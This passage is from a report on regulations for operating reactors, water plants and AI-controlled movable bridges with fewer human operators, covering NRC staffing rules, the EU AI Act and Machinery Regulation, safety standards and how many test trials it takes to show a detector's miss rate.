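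Part 55 of the same title, which covers the licences, applies to anyone who manipulates the controls of a licensed reactor, according to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Candidates take a written examination, an operating test and a medical. According to eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, each licence is valid only for a particular facility and the controls it specifies, so an operator who changes plants has to qualify again.

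The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set the crew sizes after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Before then, according to its *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, the rules required only one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator on site or on call. In the accident, a relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A lamp showed that the valve had received the signal to close, which the operators took to mean that it had closed. They then cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically. Although the operators' actions had made the accident worse, the NRC responded by requiring more operators, along with better training and displays.

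If a measurement passes a set limit, an automatic system shuts down the reactor's chain reaction within seconds, without any action by the operators. But the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6.5% of full power, or nearly 200 megawatts in a large reactor with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts. This heat has to be removed for days, and the operators have to work out what has failed and keep the cooling going.

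### Why small reactors strain the rules

In a reactor with a thermal output of 15 megawatts, the same percentage is about one megawatt. Some designs can lose that much heat through the vessel wall to the surrounding air or ground without pumps or human help. Their developers argue that a crew modelled on those at large plants would have little to do.

The crew is also expensive relative to the electricity a small reactor produces. Staffing four posts around the clock takes about 17 people, or roughly $2 million a year at $120,000 each. For a 1,000-megawatt plant running 90% of the time, that is about 26 cents per megawatt-hour. For a five-megawatt reactor it is about $51, roughly the wholesale price of electricity in much of the United States. If operators at one remote post could monitor ten such reactors, the cost would fall to about $1.30. A developer supplying a mine or a village in Alaska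 would also have to persuade licensed operators to live there.

The table of crew sizes in paragraph (m) doesn't fit some designs because it has no entry for more than two reactors run from one control room. NuScale, an American developer, designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted its plan to run all 12 with three licensed operators, fewer than the table requires for a single conventional reactor. The owner of a plant licensed under the older rules can request an exemption from the table, a procedure covered in the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*, but a developer who wants to sell dozens of identical reactors would prefer a rule that fits them.

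### Plants that need no human action

That rule is 10 CFR part 53, an optional alternative to the older licensing rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final text on 30 March 2026, according to its *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction*. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* reported that the rule took effect on 29 April.

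Part 53 requires each applicant to propose a staffing plan, which the NRC approves as part of the plant's licence, rather than setting crew sizes in a table. The requirements for the plan depend on which of two classes the plant belongs to. One class is the "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", where people help limit the consequences of an accident. For this class, the applicant must show, with studies of how people would do the work, that the proposed number of individually licensed operators is enough to maintain the plant's safety functions.

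The other class is the "self-reliant-mitigation facility". To qualify, a design has to meet five criteria in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

1. The plant meets its safety limits without relying on human action to control an accident.
2. A probabilistic risk assessment, or another systematic evaluation, shows the same for all the events that the applicant has to analyse.
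3. When the applicant lists the functions needed for safety and assigns each to people, automation or the physics of the plant, none of them relies on people.
4. Credible human errors can't disable the safety features, and a breakdown of equipment would not credibly require someone to operate them by hand.
5. The backup layers of protection don't need any important human action either.

The Maeslant barrier, which closes without a human decision, would fail these demanding criteria because it meets its legal limit only if staff repair most of the failures. The fourth criterion addresses what happened at Three Mile Island, where operators overrode a safety system that was working.

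Even a plant that meets all five must have a licensed person watching it. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually and keep someone responsible for the plant at all times. They must receive the plant's data and be able to send out staff promptly and start a shutdown immediately "from their location". The wording does not require that location to be a control room at the plant. The display requirements apply to both classes and include direct indication of whether a valve is open or closed, which the operators at Three Mile Island lacked.

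The licence itself is much easier to get. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence to anyone whose job at a self-reliant plant may involve moving the controls. Operators don't have to apply individually, but the owner must train and examine them under NRC-approved programmes. The NRC can suspend an individual's licence for violations, unsafe conduct or drug use. The licence covers "the facility or facilities" where the person works, so it could suit someone who watches several plants.

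Part 53 also allows software to change a reactor's output. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows load following, in which a plant automatically adjusts its output in response to outside signals, such as those from the electricity grid. Unsafe demands must be refused immediately, and an automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator is each sufficient for this task.

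In an emergency, the plant may depart from its licence conditions if the public needs immediate protection and those conditions offer no adequate way to provide it. A person, either a senior operator or a generally licensed operator, must approve the departure first.

Reactor companies thought parts of this went too far. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Response to Public Comments* (2026) records that the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main association, objected to having to specify numbers of support staff, such as maintenance workers. The NRC agreed and removed the numbers. A smaller company, Hybrid Power Technologies, called the requirements on designing for human use "astoundingly excessive" and wanted most of them deleted. The NRC refused, explaining that some developers want operators to do other jobs around the site, and that a review of the alarm panel alone wouldn't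 show that an operator out in the plant can't hear the alarms.

### Reactors with nobody on site

In May 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a new part 57 in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*. An executive order gave the agency until 23 November to issue the final rule, which may differ from the proposal in its details.

To qualify under the NRC's proposed microreactor framework, a reactor could contain no more than ten tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium. The dose at the site boundary in an accident would also have to stay within 1 rem, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources. A reactor that could stay within the dose limit without operator action would count as "operator-independent"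 and could use generally licensed operators. This test is simpler than part 53's five criteria and applies to reactors that could do less harm.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary, *Proposed Part 57*, lists remote and autonomous operation among the options an applicant could propose. If a plant has no personnel on site and uses more highly enriched fuel, its owner would have to check at least every six months, instead of once a year, that none of the fuel is missing. Power Magazine reported that a single licensed operator might oversee a fleet of reactors.

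The NRC considered paragraphs (k) and (m) too prescriptive for most of these plants, but it kept the licensed operator, partly because the Atomic Energy Act requires a licence for any individual who manipulates the controls. The act does not settle whether a plant must have such an individual. A fully automatic reactor might run for years without anyone moving its controls, and the proposal allows for this by keeping the general licence valid for anyone whose job might someday require them to do so.

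The NRC's other reason for keeping a person was that it can't predict every situation a plant might face. The proposal would therefore let these operators depart from the licence in an emergency, although the agency doesn't expect them to have any part in keeping the reactor safe.

This is a good reason to have someone available, but it is unclear how well that person would perform. They would watch a machine designed to run without them, get very little practice, and have to act only if the design analysis had missed something. Bridge operators already have trouble noticing rare events, and drivers on Kuala Lumpur's automatic metro seldom run trains by hand. The storm or earthquake that damaged the plant might also have cut a remote operator's data link. The proposal would exempt generally licensed operators from the medical examination that other reactor operators take, because the NRC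 does not rely on this group for safety.

### The case against moving quickly

In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia objected to much of the proposal. They described many of the designs as largely untested and argued that the NRC was letting the industry choose its own definitions and standards. They also pointed out that state residents and workers would be the first to respond to a release of radiation. This matters more at a plant with no staff on site, where local firefighters might arrive before anyone who knows the reactor.

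Supporters thought some of the requirements were still too strict. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that favours advanced reactors, objected to having to consider simultaneous accidents at reactors that are independent of each other. The objection is fair as far as the hardware is concerned, but ten reactors that depend on one operator and one control network are not fully independent, since a cyberattack or a failed link could affect them all. The Dutch engineers who calculated the Maeslant barrier's reliability had to allow for similar shared causes of failure among its pumps.

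If the operator no longer counts towards safety, more depends on the people who review the design. The NRC hopes to issue an operating licence under part 57 within six to 12 months of accepting an application, but it has been losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell describing those who had left as "the very senior, most experienced folks". The rule lets applicants reuse test data from military and Department of Energy reactor projects, though the agency said it would still review each application independently. Test data should help reviewers judge whether a reactor cools itself as its designers claim, but reviewers also need the time and experience to find what the tests left out.

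### When payment is already settled

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 settled much of the question of who would pay for a nuclear accident, so if uncertainty over liability were the main reason owners kept operators, the nuclear industry should need them less than most. The act requires the owner of a large reactor to buy all the liability insurance that private insurers offer, currently $500 million per site. If that runs out, the owners of all large reactors have to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments. With about 95 reactors in the pool, the insurance and contributions total about $16.3 billion. The owner's liability ends there, and Congress would decide how to deal with any further losses. In 2024, Congress extended the act to the end of 2065.

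The insurance covers anyone who may be liable, including suppliers, and victims of a serious radiation release would not have to prove negligence. The Dujardin family in Milwaukee, by contrast, has to work out which of seven defendants was at fault and which can pay. A bridge owner has no such insurance pool, and some commercial insurers have begun to exclude losses caused by AI.

Liability alone can't explain why reactors have licensed operators. The staffing rules became stricter while the Price-Anderson Act was in force. The payment system worked after Three Mile Island, when insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still required more licensed people on each shift. The NRC relaxed the rules in 2026 because some reactors no longer depend on people for safety. The way accidents are paid for had not changed.

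The Price-Anderson Act's cap on damages may partly explain the strict staffing rules at reactors. An owner with limited liability has less reason to spend money on preventing the worst accidents, which is an argument for strict rules. Owners still have some incentive, because liability insurance does not cover cleaning up the damaged reactor, which cost about $1 billion at Three Mile Island. The act also leaves operators personally responsible. They can lose their licences, and deliberately violating the rules can be a crime.

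Existing rules exempt small reactors, those with an electrical output below 100 megawatts, from the industry pool and require at most $74 million of insurance. The federal government covers up to another $500 million. Taxpayers would therefore bear most of the cost of a serious accident at the kind of plant most likely to run without staff on site. The state attorneys general complained that the NRC had not explained how the act would apply under part 57, or how the companies that make, build and operate a reactor would share the liability.

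For bridges, this suggests that a compensation fund would help victims but would not by itself persuade a regulator to let the owner remove the tender. The owner would still have to show that something else can do the tender's job.

### Certified operators at water plants

Drinking water plants also need qualified operators, but the rules are more flexible about where those operators are. States certify them under guidelines the Environmental Protection Agency issued in 1999. A state without an adequate certification programme can lose 20% of its federal grant for water system loans.

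The guidelines require each water system to have a certified operator in responsible charge, whose certificate matches the system's complexity. Anyone who makes treatment decisions that affect public health must also be certified. A certified operator has to be available for each shift, whereas paragraph (k) requires a reactor operator to be present at the controls. The guidelines don't address treatment decisions made by software, but the operator in charge presumably remains responsible for them.

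The most detailed conditions for leaving a plant unattended are in *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, often called the Ten States Standards. Health and environmental officials from ten American states and Ontario write them, and many state regulators use them when they review designs. They include a policy statement on automated or unattended plants that treat surface water, such as water from rivers and lakes, which is more exposed to germs than most groundwater. Before designing the automation, the owner has to submit an engineering report. The main conditions are these:

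- The report identifies every critical feature of the plant, how the system monitors it and what would trigger a shutdown.
- Any major alarm shuts the plant down automatically, and the plant may not restart automatically afterwards. The system has to be able to correct the problem behind a minor alarm.
- Staff can operate all the equipment by hand, and the control system has a backup battery.
- A certified operator is on standby at all times, with remote control of the plant and close enough to reach it in a reasonable time.
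- A certified operator visits at least once a day, and staff check the communication and control systems at least once a week.
- The manual covers every condition of the incoming water, as well as power and communication failures.
- Tanks hold enough treated water to supply customers while the plant is down.
- Intrusion alarms reach the operator in charge.
- The owner runs the system for at least six months with a certified operator on duty, deliberately testing each critical component, and deals with any problems that this reveals.

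Of these conditions, the trial would be the most useful for bridge owners to copy. The Coast Guard often orders trials of about the same length but, unlike the water standards, does not require owners to challenge each component. The ban on automatic restarts resembles the emergency-stop rule in Moses and Costa's bridge guidelines.

Texas, which is not one of the ten states, has a shorter rule. A surface water plant must normally have an operator with at least a class C licence on duty whenever it is running. The plant can instead run without an operator on site if it has instruments that continuously measure the water's cloudiness and remaining disinfectant, with automatic shutdown and alarms that call an operator.

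This is reasonable for water because both measurements have clear limits, and customers can draw on the tanks while the plant is stopped. A drawbridge has neither advantage. A water plant's instruments can still drift or fail, so somebody has to calibrate them.

Human operators can also fail to keep water safe. In May 2000, heavy rain washed manure into a shallow well at Walkerton, Ontario. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. The two brothers who ran the town's waterworks had obtained their certificates without taking an examination. They had been adding too little chlorine and recording false readings. A public inquiry found that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors would have prevented the outbreak. Both men pleaded guilty to common nuisance, and one went to jail.

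In February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw his cursor move and raise the setting for lye from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Lye is a corrosive chemical used in small amounts to make water less acidic. The operator immediately restored the setting. Officials first blamed a hacker, though a former city manager later said an employee had probably done it by mistake. Officials also said the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that sensors would have raised an alarm before then. At an unattended plant, safety would have depended on those sensors and on the standby operator answering the alarm.

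## European and American rules written for AI in infrastructure

Reactors and water plants can run with fewer people when physical processes or simple measurements replace some of the staff's work. The officials who wrote the American rules for these plants did not have to deal with software that learns from examples. European legislators did, in the AI Act of 2024 and in a Machinery Regulation that applies from 20 January 2027. If the province of South Holland wanted a learned detector to replace the operator who decides whether a bridge at Gouda may lift, either law could apply. The two laws differ on whether a third party must check the detector before it is used.

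Most duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use or because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under other EU law. Fixed logic that only follows rules written by people is generally not AI under the act, so the act does not cover a conventional interlock and probably does not cover the decision software of the Maeslant barrier.

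### Is a drawbridge part of road traffic?

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The most detailed explanation of this point is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May. Its examples include a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre and a pressure sensor in a drinking water network. The general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

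None of the road traffic examples is a bridge that opens for vessels, but two are similar. One system recognises heavy objects on weak bridges and quaysides, and the other links water levels to "lock management for road traffic", for instance when there is a risk of flooding. The Commission considers both high-risk. Whether a detector on a movable bridge is high-risk depends on what it protects, who owns the bridge and which traffic it monitors.

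Under the Commission's draft, a safety component must protect "the physical integrity of the infrastructure", and thereby people and property. A detector that checks a bridge span for cyclists protects the cyclists rather than the bridge, so on a literal reading it might not qualify. But the Commission does not apply the test very literally, since it counts a system that adjusts traffic lights as a safety component, mainly because the system prevents collisions.

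Legislators have since made the literal reading harder to defend. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. A bridge detector clearly meets this definition. The preamble excludes systems whose only purpose is something like automation or convenience, but selling a detector as "automated bridge opening" should not exempt it, because the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people.

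The owner's status is a bigger obstacle to high-risk classification. According to the European Commission, the system is high-risk only if its user is a road authority, or an operator of intelligent transport systems, that a member state has designated as critical under a separate directive on the resilience of essential services. A national road agency is a likely candidate, but a town with a dozen canal bridges is not. The same detector could therefore be high-risk on a motorway bridge but fall outside Annex III on a town bridge nearby. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the test a narrow gateway in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

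Tying the high-risk requirements to the owner's designation fits the legislators' concerns. The act's preamble refers to failures that endanger life and health on a large scale and disrupt the economy, which one death on a town bridge would not do. But designation is an odd basis for deciding how carefully a supplier has to test a pedestrian detector. Member states also don't have to tell suppliers which owners they have designated. The Commission answers that suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and that owners can demand this in their contracts. A town that isn't on the list could also demand it.

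The draft defines road traffic as surface roads "excluding waterways", so shipping locks mostly fall outside the definition. The lock complex at Gouda would fall partly within it.

| Learned system | High-risk under Annex III, point 2? |
|---|---|
| Detector for people and cars on a road bridge, designated owner | Probably |
| The same detector, owner not designated | No |
| Detector for swimmers and boats at a lock gate | No, because waterways are excluded |
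| System that links water levels to lock management for road traffic, designated owner | Yes, according to the draft |
| Decision system for a storm surge barrier | Apparently not, because "supply of water" means drinking water and waste water |
| Pressure sensor in a drinking water network, designated supplier | Yes, according to the draft |

An owner can't avoid the category by keeping an operator at the desk, because under the draft, human involvement does not change a system's purpose. The act does exempt some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only improve the result of a human activity already completed. The supplier of a detector that gives no output until the operator has confirmed that the deck is empty might claim this exemption. The claim would probably fail, because a detector that can stop the span from rising does more than improve the operator's completed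 check.

The draft is less clear about backups. One of its criteria is whether another system could prevent the harm, and it excludes predictive maintenance software partly because the software is only one safeguard among several. Yet it includes the system for heavy objects on bridges, which it calls "an additional safety component, comparable to an emergency button". A supplier whose detector works alongside a laser scanner could cite either example.

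The act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. A detector that assists a bridge operator fits this description, but an AI that runs the bridge by itself arguably does not, because the bridge could not open without it. Read literally, the preamble would exempt the AI with the most control from the rules. A court would probably reject that reading because a preamble can't override the act's own definition, but it would help if the final guidelines ruled it out.

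### What the act demands of the human

If the detector is high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider, normally the supplier, to build it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, disregard or override its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

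Article 26 covers the deployer, which here is the bridge's owner. The owner has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it seems dangerous. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell its workers about the system before introducing it.

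Neither article requires a person to approve each opening, to be at the bridge, or to watch only one bridge at a time. Article 14 is stricter about AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. It generally forbids the user to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, but it has no such rule for infrastructure. South Holland could therefore let the detector decide that a span is clear without a person confirming it, as long as the province had assigned someone to oversee the detector.

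The word "effectively" is the best argument for a stricter reading. At Gouda, the car fell into the water 12 seconds after the span began to move. Someone supervising 20 automatic bridges could not realistically notice a mistake and stop the span in that time. A regulator could therefore conclude that effective oversight requires a person to watch every lift.

But the operator at Gouda was responsible for watching that lift, and the span still rose too far before it stopped. Oversight seems more useful when it focuses on the time before the bridge moves. The person in charge could test the detector every week with a colleague on the deck, review its near misses, and take the bridge out of automatic operation in fog or when traffic is queuing across it. The act's wording leaves room for this, but nobody will know whether it is enough to comply until an authority or a court considers a case.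 The owner and supplier would also have to decide what counts as a safe state once the span is moving.

The provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks. It requires the supplier to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but training and instructions did not prevent it in the studies Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. In its report on Gouda, Intergo went somewhat further and wanted the detector itself to be designed to discourage operators from relying on it.

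Other articles require risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The supplier must state the accuracy in the instructions, but the act sets no required figure for any use. The supplier assesses its own compliance for the infrastructure uses in point 2, without an outside body.

An owner can unintentionally become a provider. If a city buys a detector sold for counting traffic and connects it to a bridge's interlock, the city has changed the detector's intended purpose and may take on all the supplier's duties. The same applies if the city develops a detector for its own bridges and puts it into service under its own name.

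Under the act, the provider of a high-risk system generally has to report a fatal incident to the authorities within ten days of learning of it. This provision is less noticed than others, but it could be among the most useful for bridges. Public records of accidents at movable structures are poor in both Europe and America, and these reports would at least start a public record for structures with AI.

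### When the duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the bodies that would enforce and certify compliance.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, including road traffic |
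| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts; separate AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, the exemption applies to a type and model, so a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030. For bridges, this is the most important date, because public bodies own so many of them.

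If the supplier that South Holland chooses after its pilots sells its first unit before December 2027, the province might use the product for more than two years before the high-risk duties apply to it. Retraining could end the exemption sooner, and a supplier would presumably want to train the detector on images from each new bridge, as de Groot did in Zaanstad. The amendment leaves unclear whether retraining the same design is a significant change, so suppliers have a reason not to retrain a detector even when they should.

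### A bridge is also a machine

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces a directive from 2006. It defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, that has a specific application and a drive system not powered by human or animal effort. Motorised drawbridges and powered lock gates fit this definition. The regulation excludes seagoing vessels and fairground equipment but not bridges, and Dutch owners already treat movable bridges as machinery under the old directive. The regulation therefore covers the structures that point 2 leaves out, including shipping locks and the bridges of small towns.

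The EU Machinery Regulation applies when someone puts a new machine or safety component on the market or into service, so it does not cover every existing bridge. An existing bridge comes under it after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, requiring new protective measures. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part of the machine it affects.

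Adding a detector while the operator keeps checking the deck probably isn't a substantial modification, since it only adds a safeguard. Replacing the operator with the detector could well be one, because the risk of the span rising under someone then depends on new equipment, and the bridge's safety controls have to change to accommodate it. If it is, the owner or its contractor would have to assess the altered bridge much as if it were new. In either case, a supplier that sells the detector separately as a safety component has its own duties.

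Manufacturers of most machines can assess their own products. For a short list of riskier products, manufacturers must involve a notified body, which is an independent body that a member state has approved for the purpose. The list includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in.

The term "self-evolving" is poorly chosen because it leaves unclear whether a detector that is frozen after training is covered. A detector that keeps learning in use clearly qualifies, but most suppliers would train a detector, test it and then freeze it. They could argue that a frozen detector no longer evolves, so they may assess it themselves. The opposing argument is that its behaviour was learned rather than written by a person, so it is as hard to inspect as one that keeps changing. The suppliers' reading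 fits the text more naturally, but the opposing one seems better on safety grounds, because freezing a detector does nothing for the people it already fails to recognise.

The regulation also requires machines with self-evolving safety controls to stay within their defined task and range of movement, and to let people correct them at all times. They must record data on their safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer has to make available for a year. Such a record would be valuable in a dispute like the one in Milwaukee, but it is meant to let authorities check compliance, and a victim's family might have to ask a court for it.

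Before July 2026, a safety component that uses machine learning and needed assessment by a notified body would also have been subject to the AI Act's full high-risk duties. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the act where those duties do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

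The change reasonably avoids assessing one machine twice, but it has two awkward consequences. Between January 2027 and August 2028, notified bodies may have to assess learned safety components before the detailed AI requirements exist. Also, the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over includes Article 14 on designing for oversight, and those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but omits Article 26. A supplier would therefore have to design the detector so that someone can oversee it, but the machinery rules would not oblige the bridge's owner to appoint anyone competent to do so.

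A detector on a road bridge with a designated owner could be both high-risk under Annex III and a safety component of a machine. The amended act limits which articles apply to AI in machinery, but it does not specify whether that limit applies when the system also has a use listed in Annex III. If it does not apply, the owner keeps its duties under Article 26. Until someone clarifies this, a cautious owner would appoint an overseer.

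### Standards without a method

Both laws state goals in general terms and rely on technical standards for the detail. IEC 61508, the standard behind the safety integrity levels, has never suited learned software. It requires engineers to break a written requirement into smaller ones and check that the program carries out each of them. This works for a rule such as "do not lift until both barriers are closed", but not for a detector that has learned from examples what a person looks like.

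The 2010 edition mentions artificial intelligence only in a table of software techniques. The table covers only the use of AI to correct faults, and advises against it at every integrity level above the lowest. The edition does not ban learned detectors, but it gives suppliers no accepted way to justify one.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, tries to fill the gap. It asks how directly the AI affects safety, from software that makes decisions within a safety function to software with no influence on one. It also asks how far existing methods can check the technology:

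- Class I technology can meet existing safety standards.
- Class II technology can't fully meet them, but developers can identify other methods that make up for the difference.
- For class III technology, nobody knows of methods that would be enough.

A detector that can release the span has the most direct kind of influence. A well-tested image recogniser of a familiar design would at best be class II. The report's remedies include surrounding the AI with conventional safeguards so that its errors can't lead directly to harm. On a bridge, a laser scanner could independently keep the span from moving when anything larger than a seagull is on it. The span would then move only if both the scanner and the detector showed the deck was clear.

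A technical report offers only guidance, so a supplier can't claim certification to it. The international committees have been turning this one into a specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Even with that specification, an assessor would need evidence of how often the detector misses people.

### How many people have to be on the bridge?

Suppose a detector misses a person on the span with probability p. The chance that it finds everyone in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below p, testers need enough trials without a miss to push this chance down to 5%:

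(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the detector misses one person during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 ÷ p.

Only openings with someone on the bridge test whether a detector can see people. On an empty bridge, even a detector with its camera unplugged would record no misses. According to Intergo, the Gouda complex handles about 14,000 lock cycles a year. If each counted as a trial, 3,000 openings without a miss would take about 11 weeks and seem to show a miss rate below one in 1,000, but that estimate would be badly wrong.

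Nobody appears to count those, and Intergo gives no figure. The number of openings is also uncertain, because low vessels can pass without one and a single cycle can involve bridges at both ends. The complex has about five recorded incidents of all kinds a year, and 41% of them involve vehicles or people hitting the barriers. Operators also told Intergo that several road users run the red lights every day, though most of them are presumably off the bridge in time.

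As an illustration, if someone is still on the span in one of every 1,000 openings when the operator is ready to lift it, 14,000 openings a year would give 14 useful trials.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Time at 14 trials a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 21 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 214 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,143 years |

A detector that missed one in 1,000 of these people would make a dangerous error about once in 71 years. That rate roughly matches the lowest safety integrity level for functions in frequent use, but operating one bridge could not provide enough evidence to demonstrate even that level. A one-season pilot like the one South Holland plans would test the detector on perhaps ten such people. It would measure false alarms much better, because each of the thousands of openings with an empty deck would test for them.

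Under the same assumption, 112 people or vehicles would have been on the span at the critical moment in about eight years. The operators raised the span with someone on it at least twice, in 2018 and 2026, so their miss rate would be roughly 1.8%. If the law only required a detector to do better than this, about 170 trials without a miss would be enough. This estimate is sensitive to the assumed traffic, because with ten times as many people on the span the operators' miss rate would be only 0.18%. Even so, the number of trials needed depends heavily on whether regulators require a fixed integrity level or, like the Coast Guard, something at least as good as a tender.

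The owner can get more trials by staging tests, closing the bridge at night, keeping the span locked and sending people across it. Three hundred crossings would take a few nights, but they would not be 300 independent trials if the same two people crossed in the same weather. Suppose the testers make 30 crossings on each of ten nights, and results from the same night have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (29 × 0.2), or 6.8. The 300 crossings are then equivalent to about 44 independent ones, and even with no misses they show only that the miss rate is below about 7%. Varying the weather, clothing, posture and position on the span helps more than adding crossings.

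Requiring a perfect score would also fail good products fairly often. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 on average has about a 26% chance of missing at least one in 300 trials. The test plan has to specify in advance what happens after a failure, because otherwise a supplier can repeat the test until it passes.

Suppliers could pool results from many bridges. A hundred bridges with Gouda's traffic would cut the 214 years to about two. Owners would have to share their logs, including those that show failures, and the cameras would have to be similar enough for results from one bridge to apply at another. Suppliers would also have to repeat at least part of the testing for each retrained version. Owners could start collecting results now by running a detector that isn't connected to the bridge's controls and comparing its output with recorded images of every opening.

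### Right once, or right every time

Modern AI systems recognise things much better than the detectors of a few years ago, but even the best can be inconsistent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 leading models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

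Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped with pictures far less than with text.

These figures don't predict how a bridge detector would perform, because the researchers tested general-purpose models and chose questions whose failures are surprising. A detector trained for one fixed camera has a much narrower job and can use many frames for each decision. But extra frames only help if the errors are unrelated. A man in a dark suit on a dark deck looks much the same in every frame, so a detector that misses him once may keep missing him for a minute.

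An acceptance test for a bridge should borrow this method by taking one scene and varying it slightly, for example by showing the couple with the umbrella, without it, two metres to the left, at dusk and through a wet lens. The supplier should get credit only if the detector finds the couple in every version. Kelly and colleagues also found that the five best models solved every family if one success in several tries was enough, which is the kind of result a sales demonstration shows.

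### Montana's right to compute

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act. The state law that most directly addresses AI in control of infrastructure is Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed in April 2025. Unlike the AI Act, it mainly protects people who own and use computers from government restrictions. Any state or local restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to limits on free speech, and few regulations pass it easily.

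A short section requires the deployer of an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan the deployer has already prepared under federal requirements is enough. The duty arises after deployment, whereas European suppliers must show compliance before they sell.

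An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required deployers to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Some descriptions of the act still mention a shutdown requirement, but the enacted text contains only the policy. It does not require an outside assessment, a test before use or a named person in charge.

Montana has little need for drawbridges, so the act matters more as a model for other states. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for conservative state legislators, has promoted a version, and legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio, among others, have proposed similar measures. In a state with busy waterways, such a law could affect whether a bridge must have a tender on site. If the state ordered a private railway to keep a tender alongside its detector, the railway could argue that the order restricts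 its lawful use of a computer. The state would reply that preventing deaths is a compelling interest, but it would also have to show that no less restrictive rule would be enough. A city that keeps tenders on its own bridges would not face this challenge, because it isn't restricting anyone else's computer. A state law of this kind also could not weaken the Coast Guard's federal conditions.

### Advice from the security agencies

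In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partners including the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes, such as the controller that moves a bridge span.

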